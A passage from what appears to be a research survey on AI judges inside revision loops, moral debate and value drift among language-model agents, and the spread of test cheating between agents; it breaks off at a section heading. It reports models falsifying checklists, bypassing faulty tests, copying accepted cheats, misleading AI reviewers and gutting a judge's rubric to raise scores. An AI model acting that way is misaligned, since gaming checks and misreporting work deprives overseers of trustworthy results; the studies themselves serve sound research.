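In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied a longer loop with more outside checks. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agent then posted the result on a shared forum and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The evaluator scored about 150 methods per behaviour, or about 30 per agent.

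The standard was a set of three to five benchmarks, some scored by rules and others by an AI judge. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The evaluator took the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that work on every benchmark. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the three gaps would score 25%, and one that closed 60%, 60% and 0% would score zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

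The leading method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers used that benchmark to choose methods for further tests, and the chosen methods did better than no training in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the highest of 150 noisy scores will be too high on average, so the comparison mainly shows the value of making many attempts and scoring them.

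It is less clear how much the agents helped one another. In a test on sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each figure came from one run, and the system with the forum scored 29.4% in another comparison. The difference between its two scores is about as large as the forum's apparent effect.

### How a score can rise by itself

Suppose a judge passes or fails each draft. Let a be the share of drafts that are good, m the share of good drafts that the judge wrongly fails, and f the share of bad drafts that it wrongly passes. The pass rate is then

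a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

The judge's pass rate rises if revision produces more good drafts, but also if it makes bad drafts more convincing, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish between the two. Suppose 60% of drafts are good (a = 0.6), and the judge rejects 10% of the good drafts (m = 0.1) and passes 30% of the bad ones (f = 0.3). The pass rate is then 66%. If f rises to 0.7, the pass rate rises to 82%, although no more drafts are good.

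The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues was the first to show this clearly in a revision loop. The judge inside the loop saw earlier versions of each essay. A second judge used the same model and rubric, but saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions. Three people also rated each version, and none saw two versions of the same essay from one run.

All the raters scored the original essays similarly. As GPT-3.5's scores inside the loop diverged from the human ratings, its scores as an outside judge stayed close to them. GPT-3.5 could therefore judge the revised essays more accurately than it did inside the loop. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the inside judge and the human raters saw continued improvement. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human ratings of its later essays did rise.

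An agent that can edit files has other ways to raise its score. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues gave models a research checklist that they could no longer complete honestly. In 10,000 single attempts, GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist to earn a high score. When it could see its score, reflect and try again, it falsified the checklist in 2% of runs, and the most susceptible of the stronger models did so in up to 97%. The task offered no honest way to get a high score, so these rates don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

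### When author and judge share a conversation

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Shared context seems to matter more than long context, perhaps because it leads both to misread the rubric in the same way. But each condition had only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a smaller gap.

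Newer models also judge their own work less accurately in the conversation where they produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, on tasks such as rating code fixes. In a fresh conversation, a working fix was rated above a broken one about 99% of the time. When the model rated a fix in the same reply that contained it, this fell to 89%, mainly because ratings of broken fixes rose. Allowing more reasoning did not reliably help.

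Starting a new conversation for the judge is an easy precaution, but hiding who wrote the text may also be necessary. Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling a model it had written something had very little effect. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that all ten gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's.

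### What newer models have changed

Revision guided by a judge can still improve work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that one such revision raised scores from a separate AI grader, GPT-OSS-120B, in all eight settings tested, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Feedback from a Qwen model produced larger gains than feedback from a smaller GPT-OSS model, so bias toward the grader's own model family can't explain the result.

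*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) found that rising scores from the inside judge remain hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 revised patent drafts over four rounds. When the model used little reasoning, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the judge's feedback and to 6.33 without it. About 70% of the gain therefore came from revision alone.

A patent attorney independently scored 22 drafts. The judge's overall scores correlated with the attorney's at 0.72 but were 1.85 points higher on average, which is more than the total gain from revision. The correlation was high for figures (0.83) but near zero for how well the application would withstand examination (0.04). The low correlation for the strength of the legal claims (0.10) is less worrying because the two scores typically differed by only a third of a point. The attorney's ratings don't show whether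 the drafts improved from round to round.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak used automatic checks rather than another judge's opinion to measure the effect of feedback. They varied whether the judge could see the material an answer had to respect, such as the user's instructions or a source document. The table gives the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one round.

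| Feedback | Following instructions | Answering from a source | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Judge without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Judge with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Exact report from the checker | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On the instruction-following task, feedback from the judge without the material led the author to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that it had already met. When told to revise without any feedback, the author fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller test over three rounds, feedback from the judge without the material lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. With feedback from a judge that had the material, the share rose to about 93%.

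A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements still lowered the result by eight points. This could easily happen in practice, for example if an agent reviewing the reply to the daughter couldn't see the care home's rules. The informed judge's ability also mattered. The table's results came from a Gemini judge, while an informed Claude Haiku 4.5 judge improved results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points.

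The instruction to revise was most harmful in maths, where it led the author to abandon 69 of 265 correct solutions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a similar problem when converting images of tables into text. Keeping the first output was the safest policy, and removing the judge's feedback didn't reduce the average damage on one of the two datasets. A loop therefore needs a way to keep an output unchanged when it is already good.

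### A worked example of when to stop

Suppose an agent revises a large set of replies to families like the daughter's. A judge inside the loop scores every version from 1 to 10, and so do dementia nurses who never send the agent feedback. These average scores are illustrative.

| Round | Inside judge | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
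| 5 | 8.7 | 5.6 |

The first two rounds might add useful advice about what to say in the evening. Later rounds might add reassuring phrases that score well with the judge but that the nurses find tiresome. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they overtrained a model on an AI judge's preferences, and its responses began to include phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Let Iₖ be the inside score after round k and Oₖ the outside score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a warning for loops that rewrite an agent's instructions, which compares results on the cases used for revision with results on cases held back. Applied here, it gives a warning when

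Iₖ > Iₖ₋₁ and Oₖ ≤ Oₖ₋₁.

This first happens in round 3. The agent should stop there and return the version from round 2. If it instead continued until the inside score stopped rising, it would go past round 5, and by then the replies would be worse than after round 1.

The small drop in the nurses' ratings in round 3 could be due to chance. If the margin of error were 0.3 points, one more round would show whether the drop was real, and the agent would still return to round 2. Choosing the best of several rounds also makes its score look slightly too high, so other nurses should rate the chosen version. Chen and colleagues likewise selected methods on one hidden benchmark and then tested them with simulated conversations.

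The two scores diverge more often in longer loops. In *SpecBench* (2026), 26% of agents' code-optimisation runs had improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones after 10 steps, and 58% had after 100. The same pattern appears when a score is used to train a model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward score kept rising on counselling and creative writing after measured quality had begun to fall.

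### What an outside check can catch

A loop can exploit an outside check too, if the check decides which version to keep. In Wahi's early prototype, one model rewrote a code judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The model replaced the entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge then produced unreadable output, which the software recorded as a 3 out of 5 on every quality. Those 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, so the software kept the broken instructions. A simple test for readable output would have caught this, and Wahi now lets such tests overrule an AI judge's approval.

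Chen and colleagues combined several checks, and their monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the AI reviewer, but none of those attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard.

In a later trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it scored 65% on simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agents were optimising the conversation score directly, so the result is weaker evidence of real improvement than success on a benchmark they had never seen.

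When there is no outside check, a judge can still work out its own answer before it approves another. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model to satisfy a judge on maths problems. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which had to agree unanimously, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, an example of correlated errors among judges. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers. This method works if the judge can solve the problem, but not when good answers are hard to match against the judge's own, as with the daughter's question.

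*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research has a similar difficulty, because neither people nor agents can reliably check the work. A loop could then produce convincing results that contain serious errors nobody notices. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used avoid part of this problem because they cover behaviour that researchers already know how to measure.

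People outside the loop usually have to check judgements of value, and they need to rate the revised work as well as the first drafts. The judge inside Pan's loop agreed with human raters about the original essays, so testing it before the loop began would have found nothing wrong.

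## Experiments on moral judgements and values in groups

When agents debate a moral question, such as whether a daughter may let her widowed mother believe that her husband is still alive, researchers can measure how the agents' judgements change. But they need a further standard to call the change good or bad, unlike in a debate about a maths problem, where the final answer is right or wrong.

Suppose five agents rate how acceptable this is from 1 to 7, and their first ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If they all end at 4, they have converged, but the average hasn't moved. If they end at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the average has risen by a point, but they disagree as much as before. Judging whether either change is an improvement requires a standard other than the ratings, such as the views of nurses and families, a professional code, or whether the agents' judgements stay the same when the question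 is reworded. These standards can conflict, since a group might agree with most families and still break the care home's rules.

### More willing to sacrifice one person

Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, counting everyone equally. In experiments on moral dilemmas, a utilitarian judgement usually means judging it acceptable to harm one person or break a moral rule because more people benefit.

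In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes agents more utilitarian. Agents running on six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rated actions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Some rated each action alone, while others discussed it with one or two copies of the same model for six rounds, aiming for consensus, and then rated it privately.

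Discussion raised the ratings in personal dilemmas, where someone must harm a person directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. The shift was 0.594 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale rose by a factor of about 1.8. If lone agents gave a rating of 5 or more 20% of the time, agents in groups would do so about 31% of the time. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly. Gemma 3 shifted most. GPT-4.1 shifted least, and its change was significant only in triads. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, for example when someone flips a switch.

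In one dilemma, an enemy doctor in wartime plans to perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children. The parent must choose which child to hand over, or the doctor will take both. The first of two agents wrote that choosing "feels morally reprehensible" and rated it 2. The second called it a tragic necessity and rated it 3. Their next ratings were 4 and 5, and both ended the discussion at 6. In private, one went up to 7 and the other stayed at 6.

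The first message already contained the two main reasons for a higher rating, that the parent acts under duress and that both children would die if the parent refused. The second agent later added that the choice could show "moral resilience", and both agents then repeated this idea for several rounds. A rating of 6 is defensible, because handing over one child saves the other, but the agents reached it with few new arguments, and neither ever argued for a lower rating.

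The experiment didn't test agents correcting themselves without a peer, so six rounds of writing might have been enough to raise the ratings. The instruction to seek consensus could also have contributed.

The cause of the shift is less clear than its size. Keshmirian and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment, which found that human groups become more utilitarian because they pay more attention to consequences. They conclude that groups of models instead become less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and people close to them, depending on the model. But their results on impartiality conflict, because they report an overall increase in the text, while the results for individual models show a significant decrease in three and a significant increase in none. Acceptance of direct harm rose in five of the six models. On another questionnaire, the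 models' combined results resembled the human pattern.

The evidence that models differ is stronger. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when doing so brought the best outcome, but in a separate set of dilemmas they became less accepting of harm through inaction. On those same dilemmas, Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of harmful actions. An automatic classifier also labelled 19% of the groups' arguments as mainly expressing disgust, compared with 39% of the lone agents' arguments. Less disgust could make harm easier to accept, but the agents might equally have softened their tone because they already accepted it.

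### Speaking at once or in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had language models judge 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most, so the commenters' verdicts can't show whether a model's judgement is correct.

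In one arrangement, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, then read each other's explanations and answered again, stopping when they agreed or after four rounds. The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 dilemmas on which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | First model revised | Second model revised | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
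| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1 | 33.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6 | 41.2 | 17.4 |

These rates include debates that ended immediately because the first verdicts matched, so they understate how often a model gave way when the two disagreed. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on 33.9% of the dilemmas, so Claude changed its verdict in about 83% of their disagreements and GPT-4.1 in about 9%. Because GPT-4.1 cleared the writer of blame in roughly 80% of cases, pairs that included it tended to reach lenient verdicts.

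GPT-4.1 seemed much more easily influenced when the models spoke in turn. Nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with about 40% when the order was reversed. According to a statistical model fitted to the debates, each earlier speaker in a round who gave a particular verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2, Gemini's by 5.2 and Claude's by only 1.03.

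A likely explanation is that an agent sticks to a verdict it has already given. GPT-4.1 has its own verdict in its context before it reads Claude's when both models answer at once, but not when it speaks second. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found direct evidence of this effect in an older model, GPT-4o. They added a position that GPT-4o did not prefer to moral dilemmas. GPT-4o came to favour it in 91% of trials when the prompt described it as the model's own previous answer, and in 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. The gap was much smaller in newer models, at five percentage points for GPT-5.4.

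The debate setting also changed some verdicts before the models had read anything from a peer. Alone, Gemini blamed both sides in about 25% of the dilemmas and cleared the writer in 27%. In the first round of a debate, it blamed both sides in about 7% and cleared the writer in 51%. Comparing lone verdicts with final group verdicts would make this change look like an effect of discussion.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had a model list the values in each explanation, such as honesty, empathy or personal autonomy. When models that had disagreed came to agree on a verdict, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on autonomy and personal boundaries. An appeal to those values may have persuaded them. But a model that changes its verdict for any other reason also has to justify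 the new one, and it can do so most easily by reusing the justification its peer has just written.

Most leading models now reason at length before answering, but none of these three did. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that on questions with known answers, reasoning first cut conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. The effect of speaking order may therefore be smaller in current systems.

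### Steady individuals in a distorted population

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) used agents to represent people with different values. They built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing security and survival to valuing self-expression. Each persona had about six conversations with personas from other cultures, on topics such as the retirement age. After each conversation, the software saved a summary, including any change of mind, which the persona read before the next one.

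An AI judge estimated each persona's values from its conversations. The table uses the researchers' stricter scoring, which counts a persona as faithful only if it clearly leans towards the values assigned to it. All figures are percentages of personas.

| | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to assigned values at the start | | 44.2 | 44.6 | 32.1 |
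| Drifted during the conversations | | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Traditional and survival-oriented | 10.3 | 18.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Balanced on both scales | 19.8 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Very few personas drifted, yet with two of the models the population ended up with nearly four times as many traditional, survival-oriented members as it should have had. Both results can hold because Atif and colleagues measured drift from the values a persona expressed in its first two conversations, but distortion from the values they had assigned to it. Suppose 100 personas are assigned balanced values, but 40 of them express survival-oriented values from the first conversation onwards and never change. Then 40% of the population has the wrong values even though no persona has drifted.

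Most of the distortion therefore seems to come from how the models play their roles, not from repeated discussion. In a smaller test, removing details such as age, religion and occupation from the personas raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to 71%, while Gemma's reached only 39%. An instruction to be persuasive multiplied the odds of unfaithfulness by three to five.

The drift figures are probably too low, however. The researchers compared a persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so the comparison dilutes any late change in its views. The persona also exchanged several messages with a partner in each of its first conversations, so its measured starting position already includes any influence from those partners.

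Agents can show low drift and still be influenced by their peers' values. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) had an agent read answers from five other agents, some of which they had pushed to an extreme on one of 56 values. When the peers' average endorsement of a value rose by one point on a ten-point scale, the agent's own rose by 0.32 points with Llama-3.3-70B and by 0.61 with Gemma3-27B, averaged over all the values. Agents followed their peers less on widely shared values, such as true friendship, than on values such as preserving one's public image.

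This slope also predicts how far an influence travels when each group of agents reads only the group before it. After three steps, a shift of one point shrinks to about 0.02 if the slope is 0.28, but only to about 0.94 if the slope is 0.98. As predicted, values with the lower slope recovered quickly in the experiments, while values with the higher slope showed lasting change. In larger populations, a few agents that never change their minds can have a similar influence. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), five extremists among 104 agents moved average ratings much further with GPT-5.5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

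### Text that passes from model to model

The saved reply to the daughter may pass through many agents that never talk to one another, each reading only the latest version. Researchers study this with transmission chains, which work like the children's game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, starting from 20 human-written texts. The agents in a chain either rephrased the text, wrote a new one inspired by it, or continued it.

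Toxicity, measured by a classifier that detects rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell close to zero. Changes in positivity depended on the task and the model. Rephrasing mostly preserved the original spread of positive and negative texts, while the looser tasks changed it more and generally made texts more positive. With the two Llama models, the texts split into a positive cluster and a negative one.

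Perez and colleagues call a level that texts approach from different starting points an attractor. To find it, they fitted a line that predicts a text's score after 50 steps from its score at the start:

final score = I + s × initial score.

If every further 50 steps have the same effect and s lies between −1 and 1, the score approaches I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The position is then 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.1 after 50 steps, 0.34 after 100 and 0.44 after 150.

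By this definition, all 72 combinations of model, task and measured property had an attractor. But random rewriting also weakens the link between first and last scores and so pushes s below 1, which makes the differences in strength more informative than the presence of an attractor. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for positivity, and stronger when the task left the model more freedom.

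Testing only one reply from each model could also mislead a developer choosing a model for a long chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

A fall in toxicity along a chain of agents isn't necessarily a moral improvement. If a daughter reports that a carer swore at her mother, a chain that leaves out the carer's words makes the report politer but removes the evidence for her complaint. The instructions matter too, because telling agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible may make the chain look more stable than it otherwise would, as *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns.

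More recent experiments with chains have tracked wording instead of toxicity or positivity. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they usually settled on one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models chose words with some randomness, they kept producing new versions for much longer. Conversations can also become repetitive. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), 35 of 50 opening sentences led two models to repeat each other within 25 turns. Once a chain has settled in this way, it will preserve any bad advice it contains.

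### Moral improvement or conformity

When agents come to agree on a moral question, they may have found better reasons, or they may have adopted a view because others held it. If they found better reasons, they should be responding to the content of arguments, and the result shouldn't depend on who speaks first. In GPT-4.1's debates with Claude, the result clearly did depend on who spoke first.

Wang and Koch tried to isolate the effect of how many peers agree or disagree with an agent. An agent judged one of 78 moral dilemmas, read arguments from three peers that the researchers had told to support or oppose its view, and judged again. The two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more peers opposed them. Five more capable models held their view when two peers opposed it and one supported it, and GPT-4o was more confident with one supporter than with three. When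 all three peers disagreed, the capable models gave up their first view in 41.5% of trials and the weaker ones in 91.5%. More capable models were not always more independent, however, since GPT-5.4 lost about as much confidence as Phi-4.

Wang and Koch argue that the number of peers who hold a view is not evidence for it, and that models should respond to the strength of reasons. This holds in their experiment, because the peers were copies of one model defending assigned positions, so the number on each side was no guide to the dilemma. But replacing the last ally with an opponent also removed the only argument in the agent's favour and added another against it, so an agent that weighed arguments carefully might also change its mind at that point.

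Conformity alone can't explain everything either. If the two agents in the wartime dilemma had only moved towards each other, they would have stopped between 2 and 3 instead of climbing to 6. One then went higher still in private, with no peer to agree with. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports that in simulated groups, agents with assigned characters rarely reversed a position once they had stated it. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, the small model Llama 3.1 8B revised its verdicts more than any other model, yet its debates ended without agreement most often.

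Groups can also become more accurate as they converge. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), each agent started from the answer that a real person had given before a group discussion. The agent groups reached full consensus far more often than the human groups, which did so 24% of the time. Accuracy rose in 61% or 85% of the agent groups, depending on the type of model, compared with 41% of the human groups. But the models could already solve the task better than people, so they may have corrected the human answers from their own knowledge rather than through discussion. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so a similar experiment on one could measure the consensus but not whether the answers had improved.

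A low revision rate doesn't prove good judgement. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that instructions which help a model resist wrong peers also make it reject right ones. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its debates with Gemini. It may have been standing by well-reasoned verdicts or ignoring good arguments, and the revision rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

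For a more direct test, researchers could ask agents to advise the daughter, repeat the debate so that each agent speaks first once, and have dementia nurses and families compare the opening and final advice without knowing which came first. If these readers preferred the final advice regardless of which agent spoke first, discussion would probably have improved it. If the final advice mostly followed the first speaker, and readers liked it no better than the opening advice, conformity would be the better explanation.

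## Experiments on how rule-breaking spreads between agents

Agents can pick up misconduct as well as opinions from one another, and broken rules are easier to count than changes in moral judgement. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents a rule against cheating on software tests and showed some of them a teammate's cheat. Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, fixing the design, sample size and analysis in advance. The total of 20,111 agents includes an agent once for each round it worked.

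### A test that honest code can't pass

The problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a collection by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini. In each problem, one test requires a wrong answer, so an agent can pass every test only by cheating. Vaid told agents not to alter the tests, bypass them or write code aimed at particular test cases. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault.

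In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. In most of these experiments, software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so honest work was always labelled "rejected".

When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is labelled "accepted". With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and worked without it.

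In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because cheats would have appeared first on the problems where agents were most tempted to cheat anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

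| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect, and the second and third together added only 4 to 10 points. Across ten comparisons, Vaid estimated that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, which would raise a group's cheating rate from 7% to about 90%.

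Every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own version of the cheat, so the agents were imitating an approach rather than pasting code. The source of a cheat also affected how often agents copied it. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, while 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenter. In another, all 84 copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt.

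### Permission and method

Suppose agents that answer families' questions must never recommend a medicine, but one saved reply labelled "accepted" recommends a sedative. Another agent might copy the reply because the label suggests that nobody enforces the rule. It might also copy it because the reply contains ready-made advice for a request that is hard to satisfy within the rules.

Vaid's experiments allow a rough separation of the two. The table gives the percentage of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated.

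| | No cheat in view | Working cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No information about acceptance | 6 | 64 |
| Told what gets accepted | 44 | 96 |

Permission to cheat raised cheating by 38 points even though nobody had shown these agents how to do it, and showing agents a working cheat without permission raised it by 58 points. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because the four figures come from three experiments, and some agents worked alone while others had teammates.

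Permission may also account for some of the 58 points, because a teammate's cheat shows both how to break the rule and that a teammate broke it. An anonymous snippet of working code would better isolate the effect of knowing the method. In Vaid's first experiment, such a snippet raised cheating among lone agents only from 4 to 12 of 60, and crediting it to an accepted teammate made no difference. But the experimenter probably wrote that snippet, since this experiment came before the one that supplied the agent-written cheats. Agents copied experimenter-written cheats less readily.

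Agents copied the cheat even when it wasn't labelled "accepted". With both the label and the explanatory sentence, 81 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 74 without the label and 68 without the sentence. An agent that knows how acceptance works can run the tests and predict that the cheat would be accepted.

In their written reasoning, agents often said they cheated because the earlier cheat had been accepted, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Models' stated reasons can leave out the real causes of their behaviour, so the label experiments are better evidence. Vaid also trained a classifier on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is allowed), the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the unlabelled one 0.35. The margins of error overlap widely,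 so this result adds little evidence.

### Why rejection protects only partly

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and decided what to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Rejecting a cheat removes permission to use it, but agents can still see how it works. Any agent could run the visible tests and find that the rejected code passed them. When software assigned the labels, "rejected" also carried little information, because every honest solution had the same label. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread and recommends that systems label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

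Vaid tested several other remedies on GPT-5.6 Luna. The figures are percentages of agents that cheated.

| Remedy | Label on the cheat | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning in the team chat | None | 64 | 21 |
| One warning, six teammates in the record | None | 76 | 15 |
| Two warnings, six teammates in the record | None | 76 | 3 |
| Honest agent's note in the record | Accepted | 96 | 93 |
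| Line reversing the acceptance after an audit | Accepted | 96 | 68 |
| Admission that the test is faulty | Accepted | 95 | 81 |

The warnings came from an honest agent and named both the faulty test and the rule. They worked well against an unlabelled cheat but much less well against an accepted one. In a direct comparison using the same warning, 20% of agents cheated in the first case and 82% in the second. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach a team before the system accepts the work. But the experiment varied the label rather than the timing, so it doesn't show whether an early warning would still protect agents once the system later accepted the cheat.

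Where a message appears also seems to matter. An honest agent's note above its code in the record, explaining why it had stopped, had almost no effect. A chat message from the cheater endorsing the cheat had no effect either, perhaps because the working code was already persuasive.

Adding the audit line, which showed the acceptance reversed and the cheater penalised, cut cheating by more than a quarter. This supports the idea that acceptance works as permission, but two-thirds of agents still copied the code. Admitting that the test was faulty reduced cheating more in other models than in Luna. With the admission, the cheating rate fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 agents and from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra agents. A header describing the record as purely informational reduced cheating only slightly, with 80% of GPT-4.1 agents still cheating.

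### New problems and larger networks

Some agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. On that problem 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The habit therefore seems to depend mostly on the conversation remaining in context, unless a stored memory or later training carries it forward.

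Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent worked on one problem and saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents reduced the final figure to 12%. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where linked agents had neighbours in common, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

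Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But imitation can't explain all the cheating. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up at most 3% of the agents whose behaviour wasn't planted, so most of the first 11% to cheat had probably not seen another agent do it. A follow-up experiment suggests that other agents' failures also matter. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, whereas none did when the record was empty. Team size made almost no difference, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty.

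On the second network problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. None of them had worked on the first problem, so the result isn't evidence about carry-over. Cheating can therefore spread widely on one problem and not at all on another, even when the network is arranged the same way. The reason is unclear, and two problems are too few to estimate how often cheating would spread through networks like these.

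### Which models copy

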